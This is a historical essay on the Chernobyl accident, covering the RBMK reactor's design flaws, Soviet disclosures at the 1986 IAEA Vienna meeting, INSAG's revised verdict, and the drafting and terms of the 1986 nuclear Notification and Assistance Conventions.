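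The other flaw was in the control rods. Below its absorbing section, each rod carried a length of graphite that kept water out of the channel when the operators raised the rod. With the rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod came down, the graphite pushed out this water, which had been absorbing neutrons, and the reaction in the bottom of the core sped up before the absorber could reach it. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in. Engineers call an emergency shutdown a scram, and this effect became known as "positive scram". The effect would hardly have mattered if only a few rods had been raised, but on 26 April the operators had raised almost all of them, and the lower half of the core was behaving almost like a separate reactor.

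Shcherbina mentioned this defect in one sentence of his report, saying that the rods could increase the void coefficient as they began to enter the core. He did not say outright that the emergency button might have set off the explosion, but the leadership had now heard, at least in outline, that the shutdown system could make matters worse.

### The argument in the Politburo

A group of experts working for the commission had found the RBMK incompatible with modern safety requirements. According to the working notes of the CPSU Politburo, the experts warned that an international inspection would get the reactor "ostracized". Gorbachev quoted a written opinion from Sidorenko of the safety inspectorate that RBMKs would fall short of international standards even after reconstruction. Shcherbina proposed that the country build no new stations of this type but finish the six reactors already under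 construction.

Each ministry defended the part of the system it ran. Meshkov, speaking for the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, maintained that the reactor was safe if operators followed the rules. Gorbachev asked why Meshkov had then signed a document calling for an end to its production, but Slavsky interrupted to say that they had never signed it. Slavsky called the accident a "hand-made explosion" and asked who had needed such a senseless experiment. He said the ministry's first reactor of this kind had run for 30 years without trouble.

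Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, Anatoly Chernyaev, recorded more of the Ministry of Energy's side in his own notes, translated as *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986). Gennady Shasharin, the deputy minister responsible for nuclear stations, said that neither the operators nor his ministry had known the reactor could run away. Asked shortly afterwards whether he had known it was unreliable, he said yes, "but you will not find it in the papers", because the Academy of Sciences and its president had resisted. The two answers are compatible if he distrusted the reactor without knowing of this particular danger. His minister, Anatoly Mayorets, said that such an accident would have happened sooner or later even with ideal maintenance.

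Gorbachev also asked why Moscow had first heard of the radioactive cloud from the Swedes. Izrael replied that his committee had reported to the Ukrainian government at 11:20 on Saturday morning and had sent full data the next day. Nikolai Slyunkov, the party leader in Belarus, which lay in the path of the fallout, said his republic had never received the information. Gorbachev's question is odd because Izrael had told the Central Committee in a letter on 27 April that other countries would detect the fallout. Perhaps the letter had not reached Gorbachev, or perhaps he wanted an official to explain himself in front of the others.

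Mayorets was the most blunt about what to tell the IAEA in Vienna. He said that foreign publications had already modelled the accident, and asked whether the Soviet side should now "present lies to the IAEA". His point was practical, since specialists abroad knew the main features of the RBMK from published papers and might recognise a false account. Gorbachev wanted the resolution to promise honest information to the socialist countries, the IAEA and the world public, and he said that nothing should stay secret unless it was specifically military. In the same speech he told his colleagues not to rush to publish anything about the session.

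The punishments he proposed suggest that he took the design flaws seriously. He wanted to expel Bryukhanov from the party and to dismiss both Yemelyanov, of the institute that had designed the reactor, and the head of the safety inspectorate. In its public statement of 19 July, however, the Politburo blamed the accident on badly prepared and improperly supervised experiments on a turbine generator, as Smale (1986) reported for the Associated Press.

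### The Vienna review meeting

The Soviet written report came out in Russian on 15 August, ten days before the meeting. Four days later, Victor Stello, executive director of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sent the commission a hurried translation with a memorandum, *Soviet Report on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). The report ran to hundreds of pages in two parts. The summary, *Information on the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power station*, lists the institutes that supplied material, among them the Kurchatov Institute and the institute that had designed the RBMK. Shcherbina had told the Politburo that both institutes shared responsibility for the accident, so two interested parties helped write the account of its causes.

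The meeting opened on 25 August under a Swiss chairman, Rudolf Rometsch, and lasted five days. More than 500 experts from 62 countries and 21 international organisations attended. The audience was so large that some had to watch on closed-circuit television in a second room, according to *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (Gittus, 1986), a record by a senior official of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. Legasov led a Soviet delegation of 28. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Won't Scrap Atomic Energy Plans* that he told the audience the accident had been a disaster for Soviet citizens but would not end his country's use of nuclear energy.

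The foreign experts had not expected the Soviets to give so much detail or speak so plainly. Richard Kennedy, who led the American delegation, said they had "heard more than we probably expected", the Los Angeles Times' *Another Chernobyl 'Not Possible,' Soviets Assert* reported. British diplomats cabled home that the presentations were serious and well prepared. Legasov admitted that the first reports to Moscow had been badly wrong. He also faulted the control system's designers for not guarding against such a chain of unlikely actions, according to *Despite revealing Chernobyl hearings, nagging questions remain*, a Christian Science Monitor article by an editor at a nuclear trade journal.

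The Soviet delegation estimated that contaminated food would give the population of the European Soviet Union a total dose of 2 million man-sieverts, a measure of the combined dose of everyone exposed. Many foreign experts thought this was too high, and after the Soviet experts explained that they had deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, the meeting accepted that the true figure could be about ten times lower. In The Press' *Western experts rule out N-accident* (1986), Leonid Ilyin of the Soviet delegation remarked, probably correctly, that a minimum estimate would have brought accusations of hiding something.

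The delegation said that operators had caused the accident by breaking a long series of rules, and that features of the design had made the results far worse. The Soviet experts openly described the positive void coefficient. They acknowledged that operators should not have been able to switch off emergency systems, and announced changes to the remaining RBMKs, including a limit on how far operators could withdraw the control rods. INSAG adopted this account the following week in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. The report attributed the accident to "a remarkable range of human errors" and violations of operating rules, and said that specific features of the reactor had amplified their effects.

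### What the delegation left out

The delegation did not tell the meeting about the positive scram effect, although the Politburo had heard of it in July. The limit on withdrawing the rods was partly a remedy for this defect. Shcherbina had told the Politburo that rods would in future stay at least 1.2 metres inside the core, close to the length of the water column that the graphite displaced.

Engineers had already found the defect in 1983 at the Ignalina station in Lithuania. The chief designer informed the other RBMK plants and promised changes but made none, apparently because many in the industry believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. INSAG later called it "reprehensible" that the defect had been known for so long without anyone removing it. It also acknowledged that INSAG-1 would have been different if the Soviet experts had revealed the defect.

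Foreign experts also left Vienna with a flattering picture of the plant's past. INSAG-1 described the fourth reactor as the most successful RBMK unit. But by Shcherbina's figures, the Chernobyl station had 104 of the 381 emergency shutdowns at RBMK stations over five years, roughly in proportion to its four of the fifteen reactors. The fourth reactor may have done better than the station as a whole. INSAG-1's list of earlier accidents in which a reactor's power had surged named three in North America and left out the Leningrad accident of 1975. INSAG-1 also credited the RBMK's designers with many improvements based on operating experience and on the review of Three Mile Island. Six years later, the IAEA's director general wrote in his foreword to INSAG-7 that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island.

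The Soviet delegation described the emergency response even more favourably. The Christian Science Monitor reported that everyone in Vienna agreed the response had been superb, with iodine tablets distributed quickly and Pripyat evacuated calmly. In July, however, Shcherbina had singled out civil defence and the health services as especially slow and said that people had not known how to behave. Gorbachev had complained that children were playing outdoors and that there were not enough radiation meters. The delegation also presented the helicopter drops onto the burning reactor as a success. The Kyiv Post disputes this, citing physical evidence found later. The delegation did disclose that the dropped material had insulated the core, causing it to heat up again and release more radioactivity for several days after 1 May.

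At the close of the meeting, Legasov declared that a similar accident was "not possible anywhere in the world". Few people in the room knew that Prime Minister Ryzhkov had told the Politburo that nobody could guarantee against a repetition without serious technical and organisational changes. Work on those changes had begun by August but was far from finished.

It is not certain why the delegation kept quiet about the rods. Ignorance is an unlikely reason, because Legasov had attended the July session and his own institute was the reactor's scientific adviser. The experts' warning about ostracism suggests that the delegation feared foreign demands to close reactors of this type. Meeting such demands would have been expensive, since an official of the safety inspectorate told the Politburo that 40 per cent of the country's nuclear stations used them. Blaming operators was less expensive because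 the government could dismiss and retrain people while the reactors kept running.

The explanation also suited many of the listeners. Harold Denton, the American regulator, said he did not see much relevance to American systems. Nuclear Engineering International later wrote that Western nuclear professionals, under pressure to reassure an anxious public, stressed how the RBMK differed from their own reactors and endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error. INSAG admitted in 1992 that it had found the Soviet explanation plausible and had not tried to develop others, though it had warned in INSAG-1 that a report produced so quickly was unlikely to be right in every detail.

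### How INSAG changed its verdict

INSAG-7, published in November 1992, withdrew several of the charges against the operators.

| Point at issue | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor below 700 megawatts | Safety procedures forbade it | No such rule existed at the time, though there should have been one |
| Fall in power to 30 megawatts before the test | Operator error | Cause unknown; the control system may not have worked properly |
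| Emergency core cooling switched off | Violation of procedures | The chief engineer could authorise this and did; it probably had no effect on the accident |
| Automatic shutdown on loss of both turbines switched off | Crucial violation; the shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power; the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Too few control rods in the core | Violation | Violation, and more dangerous than the operators knew |

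For the 700-megawatt rule, INSAG relied on what Soviet experts told it in the week after the Vienna meeting. But in July Shcherbina had told the Politburo that "now" a regulation required an immediate shutdown if power fell to that level, so the rule seems to have dated from after the accident. INSAG-1 also gave the minimum number of rods as 30, whereas Shcherbina had said the minimum was 15 at the time of the accident and listed 30 among the new safety measures. The experts may have mixed up old rules and new ones. Either way, foreign readers judged the operators partly by rules that did not exist when they ran the test.

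The revision began with data from the Soviet delegation itself. In late 1986, analysts abroad used its figures for rod positions, power levels and cooling to model the accident. Some found that they could not easily reproduce the power surge the Soviet experts had described with the void coefficient alone. They proposed that the positive scram effect could have contributed, apparently before anyone in the Soviet Union had mentioned it in public. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at another IAEA conference in Vienna in 1987.

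The other new evidence came from two Soviet committees, whose reports INSAG printed as annexes. Nikolai Shteynberg chaired a commission of the state safety regulator, which found in 1991 that the design had broken many of the Soviet Union's own safety requirements. Armen Abagyan led a working group of Soviet experts. The regulator may have been readier than the designers' institutes to find fault with the reactor, but foreign analysts had identified the rod effect independently, so rivalry between Soviet institutions cannot account for that finding.

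INSAG still held that the operators had broken the rule on control rods, and it criticised most severely their decision to change the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. It was also not certain that the rods had started the final surge, because failing pumps or a burst fuel channel could have caused much the same accident. A critic writing in Nuclear Engineering International objected that INSAG-7 repeated an old error about the temperature of the cooling water, which he said he had pointed out to the IAEA in 1987. Even so, the change of emphasis was well founded, because an emergency shutdown that can increase the power is a serious design fault whatever the operators have done beforehand.

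### Inspections, WANO and the Kyshtym admission

Since 1982 the IAEA had sent Operational Safety Review Teams, groups of foreign specialists who examine how a plant is run, to countries that asked for them. *IAEA General Conference* (Hayns, 1986), a British official's report on talks held that October, includes an IAEA leaflet listing the countries that had hosted a team. They included France, Finland, Brazil and Pakistan, but not the Soviet Union, the United States or Britain. The Soviet Union was not alone in its reluctance to accept outside scrutiny. When the chairman of one discussion expressed the hope that the IAEA's safety standards might become legally binding, several countries strongly resisted.

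The first such team to visit a Soviet station went to Rovno, in western Ukraine, in December 1988. Rovno used pressurised-water reactors, the most common type in the West. Foreign teams inspected the RBMKs, where they were more likely to find faults, later. The IAEA's director general wrote in 1992 that international discussion of RBMK safety was fairly recent and that efforts to help assess the reactors had intensified only in the preceding months.

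In May 1989 the world's nuclear plant operators met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Its members exchange reports of mishaps and send teams to review one another's plants, and they generally keep the results confidential. This meant an operator could now learn of an accident like the one at Leningrad without the public hearing of it.

A month later the Soviet government publicly admitted the 1957 waste-tank explosion in the Urals, usually named after the nearby town of Kyshtym. The explosion, at a secret plant that made plutonium for weapons, had contaminated a long strip of countryside. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, had described the disaster in the West in 1976. Filipp Bobkov of the KGB had also reminded the Politburo of the region's contamination at the July 1986 session, nearly three years before the admission. He mentioned a contaminated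 lake near Chelyabinsk, evidently part of the same complex, and said a hurricane or tornado there would be a tragedy for the whole region.

Chernobyl prompted the Vienna report and the 1987 acknowledgement of the rod defect. Without the accident, no foreign analyst would have been looking for the missing cause of a power surge. WANO was also created because of Chernobyl, since operators everywhere had seen an accident at one station damage the whole industry. The accident only partly explains the foreign inspection at Rovno. It created the demand, but the Soviet Union waited more than two and a half years to invite a team, and by then it was relaxing secrecy in many other fields.

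The Kyshtym admission owed much more to the politics of 1989 than to Chernobyl. Gorbachev's promise of July 1986 had exempted military matters, which included an accident at a plutonium plant. But the contested elections of March 1989 produced a parliament whose members could question the nuclear ministries in public. Chernobyl probably helped a little, because it made the Urals accident useful as a precedent. In January 1992 Evgeny Velikhov, one of Gorbachev's advisers on Chernobyl, told visiting members of the US Congress that experience in the Urals suggested the land around the Chernobyl reactor would be more or less safe after thirty years, according to the National Security Archive.

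Soviet citizens learned much less than foreign specialists in the first years. Scientists in Vienna could question the Soviet delegation for a week about doses and fuel temperatures, but the authorities kept much of the data on health and contamination secret at home. In November 1988 the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov wrote to Gorbachev about the obstruction of *The Chernobyl Notebook*, an account of the disaster by the nuclear engineer Grigory Medvedev. Sakharov thought it illogical that people abroad should know more about the accident than Soviet citizens, and he told Gorbachev he would make sure the work became widely known abroad. The Politburo record of Shcherbina's warning that the RBMK was potentially dangerous did not become available to the Russian public until 2000.

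## The two conventions of September 1986: how they were agreed and what they require

On 15 August 1986, government experts in Vienna finished two draft treaties on what states should do after a future nuclear accident. The Soviet written report on Chernobyl came out in Russian the same day, and the Soviet delegation began to explain the accident in Vienna ten days later, so the experts worked without an official account of what had gone wrong. The lack of one mattered little, because other countries need a warning whatever the cause.

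### From the Board's decision to signature

The IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that runs the agency between conferences, decided on 21 May to convene the experts. By then the Tokyo summit had asked for wider guidelines on sharing information, and Gorbachev had proposed a larger role for the agency. More than one government had a claim to the idea. On the last day of drafting, Australia's expert said his country had played a major role in launching the negotiations in early May, and Austria's praised West Germany for urging special sessions of the Board and of the General Conference, in which all member states sit. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the file that went to the September conference, records their remarks.

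The IAEA secretariat had two months to prepare working drafts, which the agency published the following year under their original titles of "Agreement" on notification and "Agreement" on assistance. Experts from 62 states and representatives of ten international organisations met at the agency's headquarters from 21 July to 15 August. L.H.J.B. van Gorkom, the Dutch ambassador to the agency, chaired the meeting. Chile's expert thought the final texts were more comprehensive than the secretariat's drafts and closer to what delegations wanted.

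The hardest argument was over nuclear weapons. On 11 August Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain proposed that the Notification Convention should apply to any nuclear accident that might affect radiological safety in another state. That would have covered accidents with weapons and weapons tests. China also wanted full coverage. The American expert had instructions to oppose any inclusion of weapons, explicit or implied. He said that weapons accidents were not hazardous enough to the public to need detailed rules, and he also cited national security. India's expert replied that if such accidents were as unlikely as opponents of full coverage claimed, the nuclear powers would have virtually nothing to report.

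Iran's expert complained that two countries had blocked full coverage. One was the United States, and the other was probably Britain, whose expert said the eventual compromise matched the position she had often outlined. Australia's expert said the other three nuclear powers had sided with the majority from the start. If that is right, the Soviet Union was more willing than the United States to have its weapons accidents covered.

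The deadlock lasted until the final evening. On the morning of 15 August several experts, including Iran's, asked van Gorkom to try once more. He consulted the nuclear powers and returned with a new one-sentence article under which states "may notify" other accidents. The American expert told the meeting that his government had authorised him to accept it. The experts then approved both treaties by consensus, and the meeting ended at 6.25 p.m.

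They had also argued about the trigger for a warning, the use of the data and planning between neighbours.

| Proposal | Who argued for it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Notify every nuclear accident that might affect others, whatever its source | Seven states, with support from China and many others | Replaced by the optional notice of Article 3 |
| Promise not to act against the convention's purposes in accidents it does not cover | Mexico, with India, France, Iraq and others | Not adopted |
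| Notify whenever the state has taken emergency measures to protect its own people | Austria, Italy, Switzerland | Not adopted; opponents said it went beyond the Board's mandate |
| Have affected states report the contamination they measure | Argentina regretted its loss | Left out, on the argument that two sources might overlap |
| Use the data only to protect health, and not for political or commercial ends | Argentina regretted its loss | Turned into a rule on confidential information |
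| Encourage neighbours to plan for emergencies in advance | Iran | Withdrawn after the United States objected |
| Declare in the preamble that states are responsible for safe nuclear activities | West Germany | Not adopted |

The Board forwarded the drafts without amendment on 22 September. The General Conference met in special session in Vienna from 24 to 26 September and adopted them on the last day, changing little in the experts' text of 15 August beyond filling in the blank dates. Three states, the number required for entry into force, bound themselves to the Notification Convention that same day, and it entered into force on 27 October, according to a note in the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The Assistance Convention entered into force on 26 February 1987. According to the United Nations record, Blix told the General Assembly in autumn 1986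 that some 60 states had signed.

### Why it took only four months

IAEA lawyers writing in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume call the speed of the negotiation unprecedented. The experts needed only 26 days, partly because they had little to invent. The 1985 guidelines already had a trigger based on releases that could cross a border, a list of the data a neighbour needs and a contact point open day and night, and all three reappear in the Notification Convention. The main change was that "may wish to consider" became "shall", and the duty now extended beyond neighbouring states. Much of the Assistance Convention likewise came from the 1984 guidelines. Watanabe, in *Multilateral conventions*, mentions even earlier IAEA work on assistance: a 1959 plan for arranging help after radiation accidents, and model agreements circulated in 1967.

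The standing secretariat saved more time by having drafts ready before the experts arrived, and the chairman and all three vice-chairmen were diplomats already accredited to international organisations in Vienna.

The secretariat and the guidelines help explain how governments could move quickly, but not why they chose to. The secretariat had been there in 1982, when the Board declined to start on a treaty, and the guidelines had been available for more than a year before the accident. The American expert recalled that his government had made a proposal in 1981 and that other states had not been ready until the last few months. Governments with nuclear industries now wanted something to show the public. Italy's expert said it would be difficult and inadvisable to go on developing nuclear power without public support, and Indonesia's expert hoped the treaties would restore confidence in nuclear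 power.

Soviet support also mattered, because a warning system would have been of doubtful use without the country that had just failed to give a warning. The Soviet expert called the drafts the first steps towards the international regime that Gorbachev had proposed on 14 May. The treaty was a fairly easy way for the Soviet Union to show good faith, since it applied only to future accidents. In the last days of the meeting, it was the United States that had to be persuaded.

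The treaties also cost everyone else little, because they created no inspectorate and required no new equipment. Belgium's expert insisted that they should not require extra funding for the agency, and the Brazilian and American experts were pleased that they would not.

The drafters left out the question of who pays for the damage from an accident. Austria's expert regretted the omission, and it made Luxembourg's expert doubt that his government would sign the Assistance Convention. A year later, Luxembourg had signed only the Notification Convention. The separate negotiations on liability give a rough idea of how long including it might have delayed the conventions. In March 1987 an IAEA committee agreed to begin by linking two existing treaties on the liability of plant operators, and left a global convention on the liability of states as a longer-term possibility. Revising the older liability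 treaties and drafting new ones then took from 1988 to 2004.

### What the Notification Convention requires

The treaty has 17 articles, which the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) prints in full. Article 1 lists the facilities and activities it covers:

- any nuclear reactor, "wherever located";
- any plant in the nuclear fuel cycle, such as one that makes or reprocesses fuel;
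- any facility that manages radioactive waste;
- the transport and storage of nuclear fuel or radioactive waste;
- the manufacture, use, storage, disposal and transport of radioactive isotopes for farming, industry, medicine and research;
- the use of isotopes to power objects in space.

The duty to notify applies whether the state or a private company owns the facility. Berthold Moser's 1989 commentary, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA reprinted, adds that the duty falls on the state where a plant stands, the state where a private ship or aircraft is registered, or the state that launched a satellite. Australia's expert understood "accident" to include sabotage and terrorist attacks.

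A state must warn others when three conditions are met: radioactive material has escaped or is "likely" to escape, it has crossed a border or "may" cross one, and the release "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The duty therefore does not begin until a release is at least likely, but after that a possibility of harm abroad is enough. The convention does not specify an amount of radioactivity or define "significance".

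When an accident meets these conditions, Article 2 requires the state to notify the IAEA and, directly or through the IAEA, every state that the release affects or may affect. It must do so "forthwith", meaning at once, but the treaty sets no deadline in hours. The first message need contain only the nature of the accident, its time and its "exact location where appropriate". Canada's expert stated for the record that he read "where appropriate" as qualifying only "exact", so a state could give an imprecise location but could not omit it.

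The notifying state must then provide fuller information "promptly". Under Article 5, this includes the facility involved, the known or assumed cause, the likely development of the accident, the composition, quantity and height of the release, the weather, monitoring results, and the protective measures taken or planned. The state need only provide these data "as then available", and the details of the release only as far as is practicable. It must update them as the emergency develops. Other governments may use the information without restriction unless the notifying state provided it in confidence.

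The IAEA must pass a notification on at once to all parties, all its own member states and any other state that may be affected, and give the fuller data to parties and members that ask. Argentina's expert pointed out that an affected state belonging to neither the agency nor the convention would learn of the accident but would have no right to the data it needed to protect its people. Each party and the agency must name a contact point that is available at all times. Moser advises states in urgent cases to notify others both directly and through the agency, because going through the agency alone takes longer.

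A state that has supplied information must also answer further questions from affected parties, as far as is reasonably practicable (Article 6). Under Article 8, a state that has no nuclear activities of its own but borders a nuclear state outside the treaty can ask the IAEA to study whether a radiation monitoring system would be feasible. Such a system would let it detect a release that nobody is obliged to report.

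Disputes go first to consultation. If the parties cannot settle one within a year, any of them may take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. If they cannot agree on how to organise an arbitration within six months, a party may ask the president of the Court or the UN secretary-general to appoint arbitrators. This procedure is too slow to use during an emergency and could at best establish afterwards who had been at fault. When it joins, a state may opt out of arbitration, the Court or both. Indonesia's expert said that his government would do so, France's expert reserved the right, and Moser records that a number of states did. The Soviet Union could therefore accept the duty to warn without submitting to the Court.

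### Accidents with nuclear weapons

Under Article 3, parties may choose to give notice of nuclear accidents that Article 1 does not cover, so as to limit the radiological consequences. This adds very little legally, because governments were always free to report an accident. The duty to supply fuller data does not apply to these cases. Read strictly, the IAEA's duty to pass on a notice does not apply either, since Article 4 mentions only notices given under Article 2, although it is hard to imagine the agency withholding one. Moser calls the omission of weapons from Article 1 regrettable and attributes it to the nuclear powers' unwillingness to accept international rules for their armed forces.

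The exception is narrow, leaving notification optional mainly for nuclear weapons and their testing. The convention covers any reactor "wherever located", including one on a nuclear submarine, and it also covers plants that make plutonium for bombs. Moser confirms that the military purpose of a listed facility is irrelevant. An accident like the waste-tank explosion in the Urals would therefore fall under the convention if the fallout might reach another country. Switzerland's expert said that no earlier multilateral agreement had covered military nuclear facilities.

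Van Gorkom appealed to the nuclear powers to promise publicly that they would report those accidents too, and at the final meeting of experts most of them went some way towards it:

- The United States would, as a matter of national policy, voluntarily report all accidents that had or might have effects across a border.
- Britain intended to notify accidents with nuclear weapons and would say so formally in September.
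- The Soviet Union was "prepared to proceed along those lines".
- China was prepared to notify accidents caused by nuclear weapons, and its expert would recommend a formal declaration to his government.
- France would have preferred full coverage, but held that any state implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger its national security.

The French condition would have left a large gap even in the full coverage that France wanted, because nearly every weapons accident touches on national security. Japan's expert hoped that states would treat Article 3 as a legal obligation. Iraq's thought it "ensured" notice of all accidents, which is clearly wrong. The IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), prepared for the September session, only took note of declarations by "several States" that they were ready to give notice of such accidents.

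### The Assistance Convention

Under the Assistance Convention, a state that needs help may ask any other party, the IAEA or other international organisations, wherever the accident began, and must specify what it needs. A state that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help, to what extent and on what terms, but it is not obliged to agree. Parties must also tell the IAEA, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts, equipment and materials they could make available.

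The requesting state directs the work on its own territory. The helpers put someone in charge of their own people and equipment, and that person works with the local authorities. Help may be free or at the requesting state's expense. A helper deciding which to offer should consider where the accident originated and the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities. Moser takes free help to be the basic principle, but the text only permits it, and the American expert said that his government would charge for help and consider waiving the charge.

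Foreign helpers are immune from arrest and from the requesting state's courts for what they do on duty, and are exempt from most taxes. The requesting state may not sue them for damage they cause. It must deal with claims by third parties and compensate the helpers for death, injury or lost equipment. This protection ends only where the person responsible committed wilful misconduct. When it joins, a state may decline the immunities or the rules on claims, or refuse to cover gross negligence.

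These terms favour the state giving help. Argentina's expert likened them to a commercial service contract and objected that the victim of an accident would pay even for damage done by its rescuers. Luxembourg's expert found it unacceptable that a state which had caused an accident could charge the countries it had contaminated for helping them. The text does allow this, although a government that sent such a bill would suffer badly for it in other ways. The American expert, probably thinking of his own government's lawyers, defended the terms on the grounds that governments would find it easier to offer help if the requesting state accepted all of them.

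The convention also does not define "radiological emergency". Moser points out that the term could include the effects of a nuclear attack, although the IAEA deals with peaceful uses of nuclear energy. He recommends an amendment to settle whether it does.

### The text applied to Chernobyl

If the Notification Convention had been in force in April 1986 and the Soviet Union had been a party, the accident would have met all the conditions for notification within minutes of the explosion. The reactor was open and burning, radioactive material was escaping, and the wind might well carry it abroad in dangerous amounts. Article 1 does not make the duty to notify depend on what the government knows or believes, so on a strict reading, the duty would have begun at about 1:23 a.m. on 26 April.

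A Soviet lawyer, however, would have argued that the duty to notify began later, because a government cannot pass on what it has not heard. On Saturday morning Moscow knew of an accident but had been falsely assured that the reactor was intact. But Izrael said that his committee had reported to the Ukrainian government at 11:20 that morning, ten hours after the explosion, and a state can hardly plead ignorance of what its own agencies know. By about seven on Sunday morning, in the thirtieth hour, the government commission had told Moscow how serious the accident was. It seems that no honest government could have thought itself free to wait after that. Izrael wrote that afternoon that other countries would detect the fallout, which left no excuse for delay. Moscow informed foreign governments and the IAEA on 29 April, more than 70 hours after the explosion, and so would have been at least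 40 hours late, counting from Sunday morning.

A notice sent at seven on Sunday would have reached Stockholm about 26 hours before the alarm at Forsmark. It would probably not have arrived before the fallout, which took about a day to reach Sweden, but countries further along the fallout's path would have had more time to prepare. Moscow would not have needed to work out which states to warn, because after a single message the IAEA would have been obliged to tell everyone.

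A reluctant government could still have delayed, most easily by denying that the accident met the threshold. On 29 April Moscow told other governments that the contamination exceeded permitted levels but did not require special protective measures. On Saturday and Sunday it could have claimed that such a release had no "radiological safety significance" abroad. The claim would have been weak, since the test is whether the release "could" matter, but nobody had the authority to overrule it in time.

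Moscow could also have avoided collecting data, because the convention does not oblige a state to measure anything and requires it to send only the data it has. Moscow had few measurements on Saturday, so it would have had little to send under Article 5. Even after Sunday, a message giving only the time, the place and the words "reactor accident" would have satisfied the duty to notify, and Moscow could have taken days to send the rest while it argued about what "promptly" meant.

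Article 6 obliges a state to answer questions only if it is already "providing information" under the convention. Moscow had provided none by 28 April, when Swedish officials asked whether any Soviet nuclear station had leaked, and it falsely denied a leak. Had the convention been in force, the denial would have been evidence that Moscow had broken Article 2, but Article 6 would not have entitled Sweden to an answer.

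The convention would not have directly helped the people of Pripyat, because its duties are between governments. Unlike the guidelines of 1985, it does not cover informing the public, at home or abroad.

### The criticisms, and what a stricter text might have cost

Delegates criticised the threshold before they adopted the treaty. Italy's expert refused to join the consensus on the convention's scope because the state where the accident happened would itself judge whether the release was likely to cross a border and matter there. The Dutch expert shared this concern. The Swiss expert pointed out that European countries had interpreted the same international radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl, so they were likely to disagree about "significance" as well. He wanted the IAEA and the World Health Organization to define the term. Canada, Portugal and Austria also asked for a clearer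 definition, and van Gorkom listed thresholds among the matters that might need further study.

Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed a rule that would have removed much of the doubt by requiring a state to notify others if it had taken emergency measures to protect its own population, whatever it thought about effects abroad. At Chernobyl, the duty would clearly have applied by 2 p.m. on 27 April, when buses began to evacuate Pripyat. The rule would have tied the duty to an action other states can see instead of a government's private estimate of the risk. But it might also have given a secretive government a reason to delay evacuation. The Dutch expert accepted the final text on the understanding that it already covered accidents of this kind, but that understanding appears only in the record of the meeting, not in the treaty.

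*Cherobyl* (the title is misspelt), a law-review note, recommended amending the convention to cover nuclear incidents as well as accidents. An event that releases no radioactive material can still reveal a dangerous fault, as the failures that RBMK operators never heard about had shown. Plants therefore have good reason to exchange reports of such events, but this is a poor reason to include them in an emergency notification system, which works better if it is seldom used.

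The convention's other weakness is enforcement. It provides for no inspections to check whether a state has told the truth and no penalty if it has not. Oddly, no delegate asked for either in the statements at the final meeting. Those who wanted more asked for wider coverage or a clearer trigger for notification, and seem to have assumed that governments would comply. They may also have counted on radiation monitors abroad, since Chernobyl had shown that a large release would not stay secret for long.

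The usual defence of the text is that fewer states would have joined a stricter one. East Germany's expert said that the conventions could not work without broad, even universal, adherence. Japan's expert said that everyone had made sacrifices and had gained universality in return. India's expert thought that the meeting was recommending treaties with "congenital defects", but did not obstruct them. Sweden's expert stressed that states which joined would accept binding obligations new to multilateral treaties, and suggested that neighbours could agree on precise trigger levels in bilateral agreements.

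The defence is convincing on weapons. The United States had opposed any mention of them until the day before the vote, and it would very likely have stayed out of a treaty that made notice of weapons accidents compulsory. Britain might have stayed out too. The defence is much weaker on the threshold. The recorded objection to the Austrian, Italian and Swiss proposal was that it exceeded the Board's mandate, and nobody is on record as saying that his government would stay out because of it. Threats to stay out were not always firm in any case. Spain had repeatedly declared that it would not join unless the experts accepted its proposals for wider coverage, then joined the consensus without them. Italy had signed both treaties by August 1987. With a few more weeks the experts might have agreed on a clearer threshold without losing many signatures, although they would have missed the September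 conference and lost some of the urgency that had brought them together.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties to the Notification Convention: 132 states and four international organisations. The most recent is Kyrgyzstan, for which the treaty took effect on 17 October 2025. Thirty-one of the states have an operating nuclear power station. India, Israel and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, are also parties. North Korea signed the convention within a year of its adoption but is not on the list of parties. The agency's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* lists 131 parties to the Assistance Convention.

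## How the notification rule has worked since 1986

Nobody has the job of checking whether parties to the Notification Convention comply with it. Since 1986, governments and laboratories have built several systems that can help reveal an unreported accident. Most had other purposes, and some would be of little use if a government were determined to hide an accident.

### Who supplies the information

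Official warnings go through the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna, which the agency set up in 2005 and staffs day and night. States post their reports on a secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE), where officials of other states can read them. The agency tests these arrangements in large exercises called ConvEx-3. JOIFF's *International Nuclear Emergency Drill Evaluates Global Response to Simulated Reactor Crisis* describes one in which teams from seven countries, including Sweden and the United States, measured radiation from the air and on the ground. The exercises are based on the assumption that the government wants to report its accident and get help.

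The public usually learns how severe an accident is from its rating on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 1 (anomaly) to 7 (major accident). The state where the event happened chooses the rating, and the IAEA has no power to correct it.

The European Community went further for its own members. A Council decision of December 1987 requires a member to alert the others when it decides to take widespread measures to protect its population in a radiological emergency. Austria, Italy and Switzerland had failed to get a similar trigger into the convention a year earlier. Russia does not belong to the alert system, known as ECURIE.

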